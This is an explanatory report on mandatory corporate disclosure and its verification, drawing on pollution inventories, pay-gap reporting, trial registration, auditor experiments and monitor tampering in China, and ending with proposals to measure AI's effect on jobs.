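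A fixed measure can make companies' reports more accurate and change what companies do, but neither effect guarantees the other. A factory might report its lead releases correctly and release just as much the next year. Another might cut its releases because its neighbours read its figures, even if those figures were understated.

### Toxic chemicals from US factories

In 1984 gas escaped from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Two years later the US Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) so that people could find out which chemicals nearby factories were releasing. A manufacturing plant must report if it has more than 10 full-time employees and makes or uses more than a threshold amount of a listed chemical, according to Currie and Schmieder's *Fetal Exposures to Toxic Releases and Infant Health* (2008). By 1 July, the plant must file a separate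 form for each chemical covering the previous calendar year and state whether the chemical went into the air, water or ground. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then publishes the figures for each plant.

A plant that doesn't file risks a fine, which was $27,500 a day for each violation when Currie and Schmieder wrote. That was 55 times New York's maximum daily penalty for a missing layoff notice. The EPA carried out more than 3,200 inspections in the first five years and fined 683 facilities for failing to report. An enforcement drive in Minnesota found many plants that hadn't filed, but they were mostly small polluters, so the totals barely changed.

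The law is much looser about how a plant calculates its figures. Plants can choose their methods, and EPA's *Air Pollutant Report Help* warns that accuracy varies widely. Many plants multiply their output or the amount of equipment they have by standard leak rates instead of measuring their emissions. ProPublica's *The EPA Let Companies Estimate Their Own Pollution Levels* reports that when the EPA made 20 plants install temporary monitors at their fences, 36 of 37 comparisons showed more pollution than the plants' estimates implied.

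*Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the air emissions that plants reported to the TRI with readings from EPA pollution monitors. Plants had reported large drops, but the monitors did not always record similar ones. Monitors also pick up pollution from traffic and other factories, so a mismatch doesn't prove that any one plant's report was wrong.

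De Marchi and Hamilton therefore looked at the first digits of the reported figures too. In many large sets of numbers, the share that begin with a digit d follows Benford's law:

share = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

About 30% of the numbers begin with 1, and fewer than 5% begin with 9. People who guess or round their figures tend to produce a different pattern. Where the monitor readings for a chemical followed a declining pattern, the plants' reports should have followed one too. The reports for lead and nitric acid did not, which suggests that plants did not report accurate estimates of these two heavily regulated chemicals.

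A later test had more favourable results. *Validating self-reported Toxic Release Inventory data using Benford's Law* (2024) examined total releases from 7,684 facilities and found that the digits closely followed Benford's law, which it took as a sign that errors and manipulation were not widespread. But combining a plant's releases of all chemicals could hide a problem with one of them. The test also can't detect a uniform understatement, because the first digits would still follow Benford's law if every plant halved its figures.

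Some errors make companies look worse. ProPublica investigated dangerous emissions reported in the inventory and found that they had never happened.

Even with these errors, the inventory contains real information about pollution, since its figures track birth outcomes in a way that invented figures probably would not. Currie and Schmieder compared reported releases with birth records for the same US counties over time. When reported releases were higher, pregnancies were shorter and babies weighed less. The effects were larger for chemicals thought to harm fetal development. They were also larger for leaks near the ground than for smoke from stacks, which travels further.

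Stricter rules improved some of the figures. The EPA tightened its reporting requirements for lead in 2001, and *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved* (2014), again using Benford's law, found that the numbers became significantly more accurate. The campaign group EWG says that total reported pollution and disposal rose by almost 50% when the EPA required fuller disclosure of 20 long-lasting chemicals. The most likely reason is that companies had to count more of their pollution, not that they produced more.

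It is harder to show that the TRI made factories cleaner. Reported releases fell by about 40% between 1988 and 1999. An audit of plants with large changes, which Currie and Schmieder cite, attributed more than 90% of the reductions to changes in operations and production. That suggests most of the reductions were real, but those changes would include plants making fewer goods. Companies may also have switched to chemicals that weren't on the list. Since the law covered large manufacturers throughout the country, researchers have no obvious comparison group of similar plants that didn't have to report.

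### Greenhouse gases, site by site

The Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program (GHGRP) also prescribes methods of calculation. The EPA created the program after Congress ordered mandatory reporting in 2008 and has collected data since 2010, according to Utility Dive. Industrial sites generally have to report if they emit at least 25,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year, as J. J. Keller's *EPA extends 2025 GHG reporting deadline* (2026) explains. About 8,200 large emitters do so, according to Chemnick's *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement* (2026). A utility that took credit for a single refitted power station in the voluntary 1605(b) registry has to report the total emissions of every large plant to the GHGRP, and it cannot choose a baseline.

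Two studies suggest that publishing these totals reduced emissions. Sorabh Tomar's *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* (2023) found that facilities cut their emissions by 7.9% after the data became public. Tomar argued that managers could now see how their own sites compared with similar ones. *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions* (2021), by Lavender Yang, Nicholas Muller and Pierre Jinghong Liang, compared power plants that had to report with plants that didn't, and found that covered plants reduced their carbon dioxide emission rates by about 7%.

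Some of that reduction may not have helped the climate. Yang and her colleagues also found signs that companies with both kinds of plants had moved emissions from covered plants to uncovered ones. This would exaggerate the estimated effect, because moving three tonnes widens the difference between two plants by six tonnes without changing the company's total emissions.

Requiring companies to use the same formula makes their reports comparable, but a flaw in the formula can bias all of them in the same direction. Before 2025, the formula for oil and gas companies left out some sources of methane, including very large leaks. A Stanford-led study in 2024 estimated that facilities' emissions averaged three times what the EPA predicted, according to the National Security Archive (2026). A revised formula took effect in January 2025. One consultant expected some companies' reported methane emissions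 to rise four- to tenfold, while another predicted an increase of roughly 16%. The gas producer EQT cited the new rule as one reason its reported emissions rose in 2025. Someone comparing its 2024 and 2025 figures could mistake the part of the increase caused by the new formula for a rise in actual emissions.

Gas companies have defended the program while disputing how it calculates emissions. In January 2025 the American Gas Association, a trade group, told the incoming Trump administration that it relied on the EPA's data to show how much its members had reduced methane. In the same letter it asked for wider use of emission factors that companies had calculated themselves. Investors find official figures more convincing than a company's own, and the figures would still look official if companies had more say in calculating them.

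The program's future is uncertain. In September 2025 the EPA proposed to end reporting for most types of facility (Beveridge & Diamond, *With Federal Greenhouse Gas Reporting in Limbo, States Expand GHG Reporting*). Most of the oil and gas industry would not have to report again until 2034, according to the EPA. The agency said that repeal would save $303 million a year and that the program has "no material impact" on improving health and the environment. The two studies of emissions are evidence against the claim of no material impact, though neither measured health.

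While it considered the repeal, the EPA twice postponed the deadline for reporting 2025 figures. *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (EPA, 2026) moved it from 31 March to 30 October 2026. In October the agency moved it again, to 10 March 2027, according to an EPA announcement (2026). As of early December 2026, sites were still legally required to report, but none had yet had to file its 2025 figures. Some states are expanding their own reporting rules.

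### The UK gender pay gap

British employers with at least 250 staff have had to publish their gender pay gaps since 2018. The main figure is a simple calculation:

hourly pay gap = (men's average pay − women's average pay) / men's average pay

Employers must publish the gap in hourly pay between men and women as both a mean and a median. They must also publish the gap in bonuses, the shares of men and women who received one, and the proportion of each sex in each of four equal-sized pay bands. Private employers take their hourly figures from the pay period that includes 5 April and have a year to publish. Most public bodies use 31 March. The results go on a government website where anyone can compare them.

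In December 2017 the Financial Times found that about one in 20 companies that had already filed had submitted statistically improbable figures. Several reported that both their mean and median pay gaps were exactly zero, which is very unlikely because the mean depends on every salary and the median only on those in the middle. Journalists could spot these entries without seeing payroll data because every employer had used the same measures. They could not have spotted a company that reported a 14% gap as 11%, because 11% is a plausible figure.

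*Pay transparency and gender equality* (Blundell, Duchini and colleagues, 2025) compared employers subject to the law with those just below its threshold, and found that the law closed 19% of the gender pay gap, so a gap of 15% would narrow to about 12%. One of the two earlier studies behind this paper, Blundell's *Wage responses to gender pay gap reporting requirements* (2021), took pay from linked payroll data, so employers could not have produced its results merely by adjusting the figures they published.

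The law narrowed the pay gap at covered companies by slowing the growth of men's pay, not by raising women's pay (American Economic Association, *Tackling gender inequality in the labor market*, 2025). Whether that counts as success depends on whether the law was meant to narrow the gap or to raise women's pay.

*The Impact of Mandatory Gender Pay Gap Disclosure in the UK* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021) found a smaller effect. Between the first and second years of reporting, the gap narrowed only at employers with 250 to 499 staff, and by just 0.41 percentage points. These firms seemed to have hired more women into well-paid positions. Only those with relatively few women narrowed their gap, probably because a few appointments could change their averages. But the comparison starts with the first published figures, so it would miss anything employers did to prepare for them.

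Pressure from staff and applicants may explain why some employers acted. In an article for LSE, Blundell reports a survey in which women, especially young women, strongly preferred not to work for employers with large pay gaps, while men were indifferent. Blundell, Duchini and colleagues also found tentative evidence that employers under more public scrutiny reduced their gaps the most.

### Mine-safety records in financial reports

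Publishing a figure may achieve little if nobody reads it. The US Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 provides a useful test of this. It required mine owners registered with the SEC, the US securities regulator, to include each mine's safety record in their financial reports, even though anyone could already look up the same records on a government website.

Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* describes a study in which Hans Christensen and three colleagues compared these companies' mines with mines whose owners weren't registered with the SEC. The study covered 151 registered owners. Their mines received about 11% fewer safety citations per hour of inspection and had 13% fewer injuries than the other mines, according to Woody's *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*. The safety improvement came with lower output per worker.

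Mine operators report their own injuries, and some may have become more reluctant to do so. But citations, which government inspectors issue, also fell. Together, the two declines are good evidence that the law changed how companies ran their mines. They provide little evidence about accuracy, because the companies were copying existing records.

Investors seem to have paid more attention once the records appeared in financial reports. The law also requires a company to announce promptly when an inspector finds an imminent danger and orders people out of a mine. An early draft of the study, *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, found that such an announcement reduced the company's market value by an average of 0.39%, or about $20 million for a company worth $5 billion.

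Layoff notices are public, but they are posted on state websites that few investors read. Mine-safety records were in much the same position before 2010.

### Clinical trials that declare their outcomes in advance

Regulators can't always write one formula for everyone. Trials of a heart drug and a painkiller, for example, have to measure different things. Researchers instead register each trial before it starts and name its primary outcome, the result by which they will judge the treatment. This makes it harder for them to choose a flattering measure once they have seen the data.

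The temptation is considerable. Suppose that a drug does nothing and a trial measures ten unrelated outcomes. Each has a 2.5% chance of showing a statistically significant benefit by luck. The chance that at least one will do so is:

1 − 0.975¹⁰ ≈ 0.22

Researchers who could pick their outcome afterwards would therefore have a 22% chance of reporting that a useless drug worked.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government body. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards.

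Researchers had registered all of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, before publishing the results. Twelve of the later trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If the researchers had been free to present those benefits as the main result, 12 to 14 of the 25 trials could have looked successful, about the same proportion as before 2000.

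Kaplan and Irvin don't claim that registration caused the change. Around the same time, the institute became more involved in running trials, and ordinary treatment for heart disease improved, which made it harder for a new drug to do better. Kaplan and Irvin checked whether later trials had more often compared drugs with effective treatments instead of placebos, but the share using placebos was about the same (60% before and 64% after). The 8% success rate is also low for large trials. In *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, 33 of 120 very large trials (28%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome.

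Registration is much less useful when nobody compares the published article with the register. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale et al., 2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015 against the outcomes the researchers had declared beforehand. The articles correctly reported 76% of the primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added an average of 5.4 new outcomes per trial without saying that these were new.

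All five journals were listed as endorsing a guideline that requires researchers to disclose such changes. Researchers can have good reasons to change an outcome, and Goldacre and colleagues counted a change as correctly reported if the article mentioned it. Even so, 58 of the 67 trials needed a correction.

Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a letter about each of the 58, and the journals published 23. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and the *Journal of the American Medical Association* rejected all 31 letters they received. The *New England Journal of Medicine* replied that interested readers could compare the documents themselves, a comparison that took the researchers between one and seven hours per trial. Both journals said they lacked space for every declared outcome, although their articles included undeclared ones.

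The study counts discrepancies rather than wrong conclusions, and many of the discrepancies may not have affected whether the treatment appeared to work. It treats each time researchers measured something as a separate outcome, so a missing result at week eight counts even if the article gives results for weeks two and four. The register made it possible to find the discrepancies, but it did not protect readers until somebody found them.

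### A rule that let companies choose their measures

In 2020 the SEC added a rule requiring listed companies to describe their "human capital", or workforce. The description has to cover the number of employees and any workforce measures that managers focus on in running the business, but all of this is required only as far as it is material to understanding the business. The rule gives hiring, training and retaining staff as example topics but doesn't define a measure for any of them.

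Unlike researchers running a trial, the companies don't have to commit in advance to which measures they will report. An insurer could publish its staff turnover in a year when few people leave, then switch to training hours the next year. It could say, perhaps truthfully, that its managers had changed their focus.

Elizabeth Demers, Victor Xiaoqi Wang and Kean Wu studied the first two years of disclosures under the rule and found they varied widely in length, tone and use of numbers. The rule also allowed Oracle to mention AI's part in its job cuts without giving a number.

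By contrast, the mine-safety law in Dodd-Frank took away mine owners' discretion over what to disclose. Before it, they disclosed what they thought investors would consider material. A trade article in Coal People complained about the change, which also allowed readers to compare one mine with another.

### How companies get round fixed measures

Companies can avoid reporting a figure by staying below the threshold. Suppose a plant has to report a chemical if it uses at least 10,000 pounds a year. It uses 10,100 pounds and releases 2,000 of them. If it cuts its use to 9,900 pounds, its releases fall by about 40 pounds, but all 2,000 pounds disappear from the public record. Similarly, an employer with 252 staff could escape the UK's pay gap rules by not replacing three people who leave. Regulators can also reduce what companies disclose by changing the rules. In December 2006 the EPA let more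 facilities file a short form instead of the detailed one for some chemicals, according to GAO's *EPA Actions Could Reduce Environmental Information Available to Many Communities*.

Companies can also exploit fixed reporting dates. The EPA used to publish the schedule for air monitors that run only on certain days. E&E News' *Watchdog warns industry could foil air pollution monitors* reports that the agency's inspector general warned that polluters could time their emissions to avoid those days, but found no evidence of deliberate abuse at any particular site. Similarly, an employer that only had to report its headcount as of 31 December could postpone a layoff until 2 January and keep it out of its reports for a year.

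A company can also move work to a part of its business, or to another business, that doesn't have to report. For example, suppose an employer has 100 men who earn £20 an hour, 80 women who earn £18 and 20 female cleaners who earn £10. The women's average is £16.40, so the pay gap is 18%. If the employer transfers the cleaners to a small contractor, the women's average rises to £18 and the gap falls to 10%, even though nobody's pay has changed. The power companies that shifted emissions between plants did something similar.

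Even when employers report honestly, a figure may improve in a way that lawmakers didn't intend. Slower pay rises for men narrow the gender pay gap just as faster rises for women do. Similarly, an employer that had to report AI layoffs could reduce the number by leaving vacancies unfilled instead, without saving any jobs.

The table compares the designs. Penalties are for breaking the reporting rules, not for a poor result.

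| System | Fixed formula? | Who reports | When | Detail | Easy to compare? | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxics Release Inventory | Fixed subject, flexible method | Plants above size and chemical thresholds | By 1 July | Plant and chemical | Yes | Daily fines |
| Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program | Yes | Large emitters and fuel suppliers | Normally by 31 March | Site | Yes | Daily fines |
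| UK gender pay gap | Yes | Employers with 250 or more staff | Yearly, using a set pay date | Employer | Yes | Fines through the courts |
| US mine safety | Yes | SEC-registered mine owners | In each quarterly and annual report | Mine | Yes, but across many filings | Securities law |
| Clinical trial registration | No, but researchers declare outcomes in advance | Most drug trials | Around the start of the trial | Trial | Only with hours of work | Fines for not registering, but not for switching outcomes in an article |
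| SEC human-capital rule | No | Listed companies | In each annual report | Company | No | Securities law |

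## Who checks the reports, and against what

A fixed formula stops an employer from choosing a flattering measure, but the employer can still report a wrong number. Someone has to check that number against the employer's own files or against records the employer can't easily alter.

### What an assurance provider does

Suppose the hypothetical bank publishes how many call-centre staff it laid off and hires an accounting firm to provide assurance. They first agree on which figures the firm will examine (the scope) and the rules for calculating them (the criteria). The firm works out where errors are most likely and tests the figures against evidence such as termination letters and payslips. It asks the bank to correct any serious mistakes, then publishes a conclusion.

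The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the main international standards for this work. According to the IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Implementation Guide* (2025), the bank can take its criteria from a published framework or develop its own, and the firm must then judge whether they are suitable.

The firm can offer two levels of assurance:

| | Limited assurance | Reasonable assurance |
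|---|---|---|
| Where the firm looks for risks | Each disclosure as a whole, such as the layoff count | Each way the disclosure could be wrong, such as missing people or the wrong year |
| Amount of testing | Less, with no set minimum | More, until the risk of missing a serious error is acceptably low |
| Conclusion | Nothing the firm found suggests a material error | In the firm's opinion, the information follows the criteria in all material respects |

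Limited assurance covers a wide range of checks, from those that give barely more than trivial confidence to those that fall just short of reasonable assurance. Two companies with the same wording in their assurance reports may therefore have had very different checks.

The number of records the firm checks matters, and so does where it draws them from. Suppose the bank laid off 120 people but recorded 24 of them as resignations, so it reports 96 layoffs. If the firm picks names from the list of 96 and looks for their termination letters, it will find every letter and miss the error. To find the error, it has to sample from the 270 call-centre staff who left during the year, according to the payroll, and check why each person in the sample left. A sample of 10 leavers has a 61% chance of including at least one of the 24, and a sample of 30 has a 95% chance.

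Until now, assurance providers have generally checked sustainability reports under ISAE 3000, a standard for assurance on almost anything other than historical financial accounts. It offers the same two levels of assurance. ISSA 5000, which the IAASB wrote specifically for sustainability information, replaces it for periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026 (IAASB, *ISSA 5000 FAQ*, 2025). If a company's financial year starts in January, the new standard will first apply to its 2027 report. Labour practices are a sustainability topic under ISSA 5000, so it would probably cover a report on AI and jobs too. ISAE 3000 will stay in use for other subjects (IAASB, *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Fact Sheet*, 2025).

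Countries can also keep using ISAE 3000 until they adopt the new standard. The IAASB's *Understanding the International Standard on Sustainability Assurance 5000* lists Britain, Australia and Brazil among those that had adopted it or a local equivalent by September 2026. France, Spain and several other European countries were waiting for the European Commission to adopt a standard for limited assurance, the level that EU law will continue to require. In the United States, the accounting profession's standard-setter was still aligning its rules with the new standard.

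### What a clean conclusion leaves open

If the agreed scope covers only layoffs, a clean conclusion doesn't cover the 150 other people who left the bank's call centres and weren't replaced, or the 30 it hired to support the AI system. But a provider isn't supposed to accept whatever scope the client suggests. The IAASB's guide gives the example of a mining company that reports on some of the United Nations' development goals but leaves out the one on life below water. The provider has to ask whether the company is hiding harm, but might not think to ask if it doesn't know that mining can contaminate water. Similarly, a provider might not ask about vacancies if it doesn't know that the bank's AI system answers routine calls.

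The reporting rules also affect how much a provider can demand. A company reporting under "fair presentation" criteria may have to add information beyond the listed items to give a fair picture, while "compliance" criteria require only the listed items. If a law requires only layoffs to be reported and sets compliance criteria, the bank can leave out its unfilled vacancies and still get a clean conclusion.

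Checking whether AI was the cause is harder still. The bank estimated that it would have employed 900 call-centre staff without AI, but other reasonable methods gave 950 and 1,050. A provider can check the arithmetic, ask where the assumptions came from and see whether they fit the bank's other records. It can reject an absurd estimate, but all three methods might pass. The bank could therefore get a clean conclusion whether it reported that AI had reduced its call-centre staff by 140, 190 or 290.

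Outside reviewers had verified most of the energy and mining reports that Boiral studied, but the companies still left out many damaging events. His study had no comparison group of similar unverified reports, so it can't show how much verification improved the reports. Comparing companies that voluntarily buy verification with those that don't could also mislead, because companies with accurate records have more reason to buy it and their reports might have been better anyway.

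### The Gujarat experiment

A company normally chooses and pays its assurance provider, so the provider risks losing the client if it asks too many awkward questions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different arrangement in Gujarat, India.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor visited three times to measure air and water pollution, then sent a report to the state's pollution regulator. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row and could lose their licence for false reports.

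The system still worked badly. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000. Some auditors probably reported readings they had not taken.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four parts:

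- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, not from the plant.
- Engineering colleges took new readings at a random 20% of the places the auditors had measured, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees an audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

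Near the end of the second year, the colleges also visited some plants still under the old system, so the researchers could compare the auditors' accuracy between the two groups. The table shows how much more often the auditors' readings met the legal limits than the colleges' did. It also shows how many readings for airborne particles were just below the limit (75% to 100% of it).

| | Old system | New system |
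|---|---|---|
| Excess of readings within the limits, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Auditors' particle readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' particle readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

The new system therefore reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some remained, since auditors still reported far more particle readings just below the limit than the colleges found.

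In a survey about six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than those in the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely readings vary). Water pollution was lower by 0.30, while air pollution showed no clear change. A few very dirty plants in the old system account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimate dropped to between 0.11 and 0.14, although they had reasons to think those readings were genuine.

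Nearly all the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. This is probably because the dirtiest plants risked the harshest penalties if auditors reported honestly. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where the reading was less than 1.5 times the limit.

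### Which of the reforms worked

The experiment shows that the whole package worked. It doesn't show how much each part contributed, because every plant in the new system got every part. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test the parts separately.

There is some weaker evidence about individual parts of the new system. When the accuracy bonus began, reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations under the new system relative to the old one. But the bonus started at the same time for every auditor in the new system, so something else that changed then could explain the rise. Under the old system, auditors reported more accurately if the colleges had recently checked their work at other plants, and they may have realised that someone could check their other reports too.

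Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution at plants in the new one. The researchers could therefore more confidently rule out that the new system just attracted more honest firms, or that higher income alone made firms honest everywhere.

The parts probably depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors could still win business by being known as lenient, even with occasional checks. If nobody checked the readings, an auditor could keep the higher fee and make up the numbers. A government that copies only random assignment can't assume that false reports will fall by 80%.

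Gujarat adopted much of the package. According to 3ie (2019), a non-profit that helped pay for the research, the regulator approved random assignment, a fixed fee and re-checks by academic auditors in 2012, and introduced them in 2015. 3ie doesn't list the accuracy bonus among these changes. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that software now assigns the auditors, so neither they nor officials can choose who audits whom. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) extended random assignment to environmental audits nationally, but left the fees to later guidelines.

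The study lasted only two years, and the engineering colleges could start colluding with auditors over a longer period. It also covered only one kind of audit in one state. Auditors of large companies may have more valuable reputations to protect, but research on credit ratings that Duflo and colleagues cite suggests that reputation isn't always enough. That research compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and one paid by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

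A regulator could use the same approach to check layoff counts, because a second reviewer can go through the same personnel files. It would work much less well for the number of jobs lost to AI, because the second reviewer could only make another estimate.

### Automatic monitors in China

Regulators can also reduce misreporting by taking people out of the measurement. China did this when it replaced local officials' air-quality reporting with automated monitoring. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compares reported pollution just before and just after each city switched. Actual pollution was unlikely to jump in so many cities on the very days they switched, so a sudden change in the figures would suggest that the old ones were wrong.

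Reported concentrations of PM10, a type of fine particle, rose by 35% immediately after the switch to automatic readings and stayed higher. If the automatic readings were right, the earlier figures had been about 26% too low. A working version of the study by Greenstone and colleagues found more under-reporting in poorer and more polluted cities. People also searched online for face masks and air filters more often after the switch, which suggests that the false figures had led them to take too few precautions.

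*Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) describes how some officials then tampered with the automatic monitors by spraying water near the sensors or stuffing cotton into them. In 2016 the central government took control of the monitors from the cities and paid six private firms to run them. Each firm covered cities in several provinces, partly to make it harder for local officials to build close ties with it.

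City governments also got round this by giving the firms other work. The chance that a city had awarded a contract to the firm running its monitors rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5%. After such contracts, the monitors' pollution readings fell, but satellite measurements didn't change. Officials also took less action against polluting companies near the monitors. The increase in contracts came from cities whose leaders were still young enough for promotion, which depended partly on their environmental record.

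Satellite readings are less precise than ground readings, and the cities that awarded contracts may have differed from the others in ways the researchers couldn't see. Still, the pattern strongly suggests collusion. Fisman and colleagues estimate that the collusion undid at least 65% of the reform's improvement in those cities.

Paying a checker from a central pool therefore isn't enough if the company under review can reward it in other ways. An accounting firm that a regulator assigned to check the bank's layoffs might still hope to sell the bank tax advice. India's new rules partly address this by barring auditors who have a financial interest in the project or would be checking their own work.

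### Matching injury reports with compensation claims

Researchers can also check employers' reports against records that workers start. In the United States, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) surveys employers about workplace injuries, and injured workers can claim compensation. *Analyzing Workers’ Compensation Claims and Payments* cites a study that matched individual cases from the two sources in six states. The employer survey missed almost 340,000 injuries that had kept people off work, and the compensation records missed more than 180,000, including around 69,000 that were in neither source.

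Nobody has a list of the injuries missing from both records, but researchers can estimate their number from the overlap. Kreshpaj, Bodin and colleagues (2021), in *Under-reporting of non-fatal occupational injuries*, used such a method, called capture–recapture, on Sweden's national injury register and an insurer's records. Suppose an employer's log contains 60 injuries, the insurer has 70, and 42 are in both. The log contains 60% of the insurer's cases, so it probably contains about 60% of all injuries:

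total injuries = 60 × 70 / 42 = 100

The two lists together contain 88 different injuries, so about 12 are missing from both. The estimate assumes that being on one list doesn't affect the chance of being on the other. If some workers are afraid both to tell their employer and to file a claim, the true number missing will be higher.

The same calculation could work for layoffs, with an employer's notices as one list and unemployment claims as the other, but neither list would be complete. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occupational Health* cites an estimate that compensation records contain only about 75% of California's lost-time injuries, roughly the same share as the employer survey. A mismatch would show that at least one record was wrong or incomplete, but it wouldn't show that the employer was lying.

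### Which records could check a report on jobs

Employers already give the government a lot of information about their staff. Some of it could expose a false headcount, but no single record covers headcount, hiring and occupation well.

| Record | Headcount | Hiring | Occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll-tax and unemployment-insurance filings | Yes, for nearly every employer | Yes, where filings name each worker | Usually not |
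| Unemployment benefit claims | Only people who lost jobs and claimed | No | Often, as the claimant describes it |
| Online job postings | No | Only plans to hire | Yes, from job titles |
| BLS survey of job openings and turnover (JOLTS) | Estimated totals | Estimated totals | No |
| BLS survey of occupations and wages | Estimated totals | No | Yes, but using three years of data |

Unemployment insurance filings are the best check on headcount because employers have to submit them. Companies can ignore most government surveys, and response rates have been falling, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Employer Reports in Understanding Labor Markets* (2026). An employer could still submit a false filing, but it would risk penalties, and a worker who later claimed benefits might expose the falsehood.

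Suppose the bank reports that its staff fell by 240 and that it laid off 120 people. State officials could compare the first figure with its unemployment insurance filings and the second with the number of former staff who claimed benefits. If the bank had stopped advertising call-centre jobs, that would fit its statement that it left vacancies unfilled. But new hires in its branches could hide call-centre losses in the filings, so some observers want more states to require employers to include each worker's occupation.

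Job counts can also mislead when companies move work to contractors. In the 1990s, US manufacturers moved so much factory work to staffing companies that it affected whether the count of production jobs in manufacturing rose or fell. If the bank moved its call centre to a contractor, its filings would show a fall in jobs even if the same people kept doing the work.

New occupations also take time to appear in the official statistics. "Data scientist" became a separate category only in 2018, and the next revision is due in 2028. Until then, jobs created by AI may be hard to find in the figures.

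Official surveys are more useful for checking totals than for checking individual companies. US law generally prevents statistical agencies from giving a company's answers to regulators, which encourages companies to answer candidly. But an agency can compare the total that employers report with its own estimates. If employers reported that AI had caused almost no reduction in hiring while hiring in jobs exposed to AI fell sharply, lawmakers would have a reason to look more closely.

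### Why none of these records identifies AI as the cause

The bank's insurance filings would look the same whether it had replaced 240 people with AI or its customers had stopped calling. To tell which happened, researchers need to know which companies use AI and compare them with similar ones that don't. The Census Bureau asks companies about their use of AI, and whether it is raising or lowering their employment, in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. It can link its surveys to employment records over time. Even then, companies that adopt AI may differ from the rest in other ways, which is also a problem for the payroll studies.

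Employers can give badly incomplete answers when asked why they cut jobs. When BLS asked about mass layoffs, employers attributed an average of 11,000 layoffs a year from 2004 to 2011 to moving work abroad, according to the Congressional Research Service. Later studies linked competition from Chinese imports to the loss of about 76,000 US manufacturing jobs a year over the same period.

The figures measure different things, and employers may have answered honestly. BLS asked only about layoffs that led to at least 50 benefit claims. A furniture maker that lost customers to Chinese competitors had not moved any work abroad, and might have blamed weak demand for its layoffs. A company that loses customers to a competitor using AI could make the same mistake.

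### Adding AI to official surveys

In March 2026 nine US senators from both parties, led by Mark Warner and Josh Hawley, urged the Labor Department, BLS and the Census Bureau to collect better data on AI. Their letter, published in the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Bipartisan Senators Push for Better Federal Data on AI’s Impact* (2026), recommended changes to three surveys:

- The Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the unemployment rate, would add occasional sets of questions on AI and people's tasks.
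- JOLTS would ask for the occupations and wages of people whom employers hire and people who leave. It would also ask how many hires, job postings and layoffs were "directly related" to AI.
- The National Longitudinal Survey, which follows young Americans for years, would start a new group and ask its members about AI.

The question about occupations is the most useful proposal for JOLTS. Employers can answer it from personnel files, and the answers could show within months whether companies were hiring fewer junior programmers or claims handlers. The question about jobs "directly related" to AI would bring back all the problems of attribution, although employers would have less reason to exaggerate in a confidential survey.

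The household survey could avoid asking anyone why a job was lost. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* proposes adding three short monthly questions, including whether and how often people use generative AI at work. The survey interviews the same households in several months, so researchers could see whether people who used AI in March still had jobs in June. But people who use AI may differ from those who don't, and someone can lose a job to AI without ever having used it.

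Official statisticians have done more to measure AI use than to measure its effects on jobs. In a March 2026 household survey, about 55% of workers had used AI on the job for at least one of 11 tasks, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026). Among those who had used it in the previous week, 31% said it had saved them one to two hours. These answers don't show whether the workers' employers then needed fewer people.

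BLS plans to add questions about AI to its time-use survey for two years from January 2027, according to FedScoop's *Labor seeks public feedback ahead of nationwide AI survey launch* (2026). People would report whether they have used AI tools and for which tasks, and would also give a diary of a whole day. As of mid-2026, BLS still needed clearance from the White House budget office.

The changes to JOLTS have moved more slowly. In June the Congressional Research Service still described questions on occupation as a suggestion. The AI DATA Act would modernise JOLTS and other surveys to help track AI's effects, according to the Office of Senator Mark Kelly (2026). A House bill, the *AWARE Act* (House Committee on Education and Workforce, 2026), also aims to improve the data.

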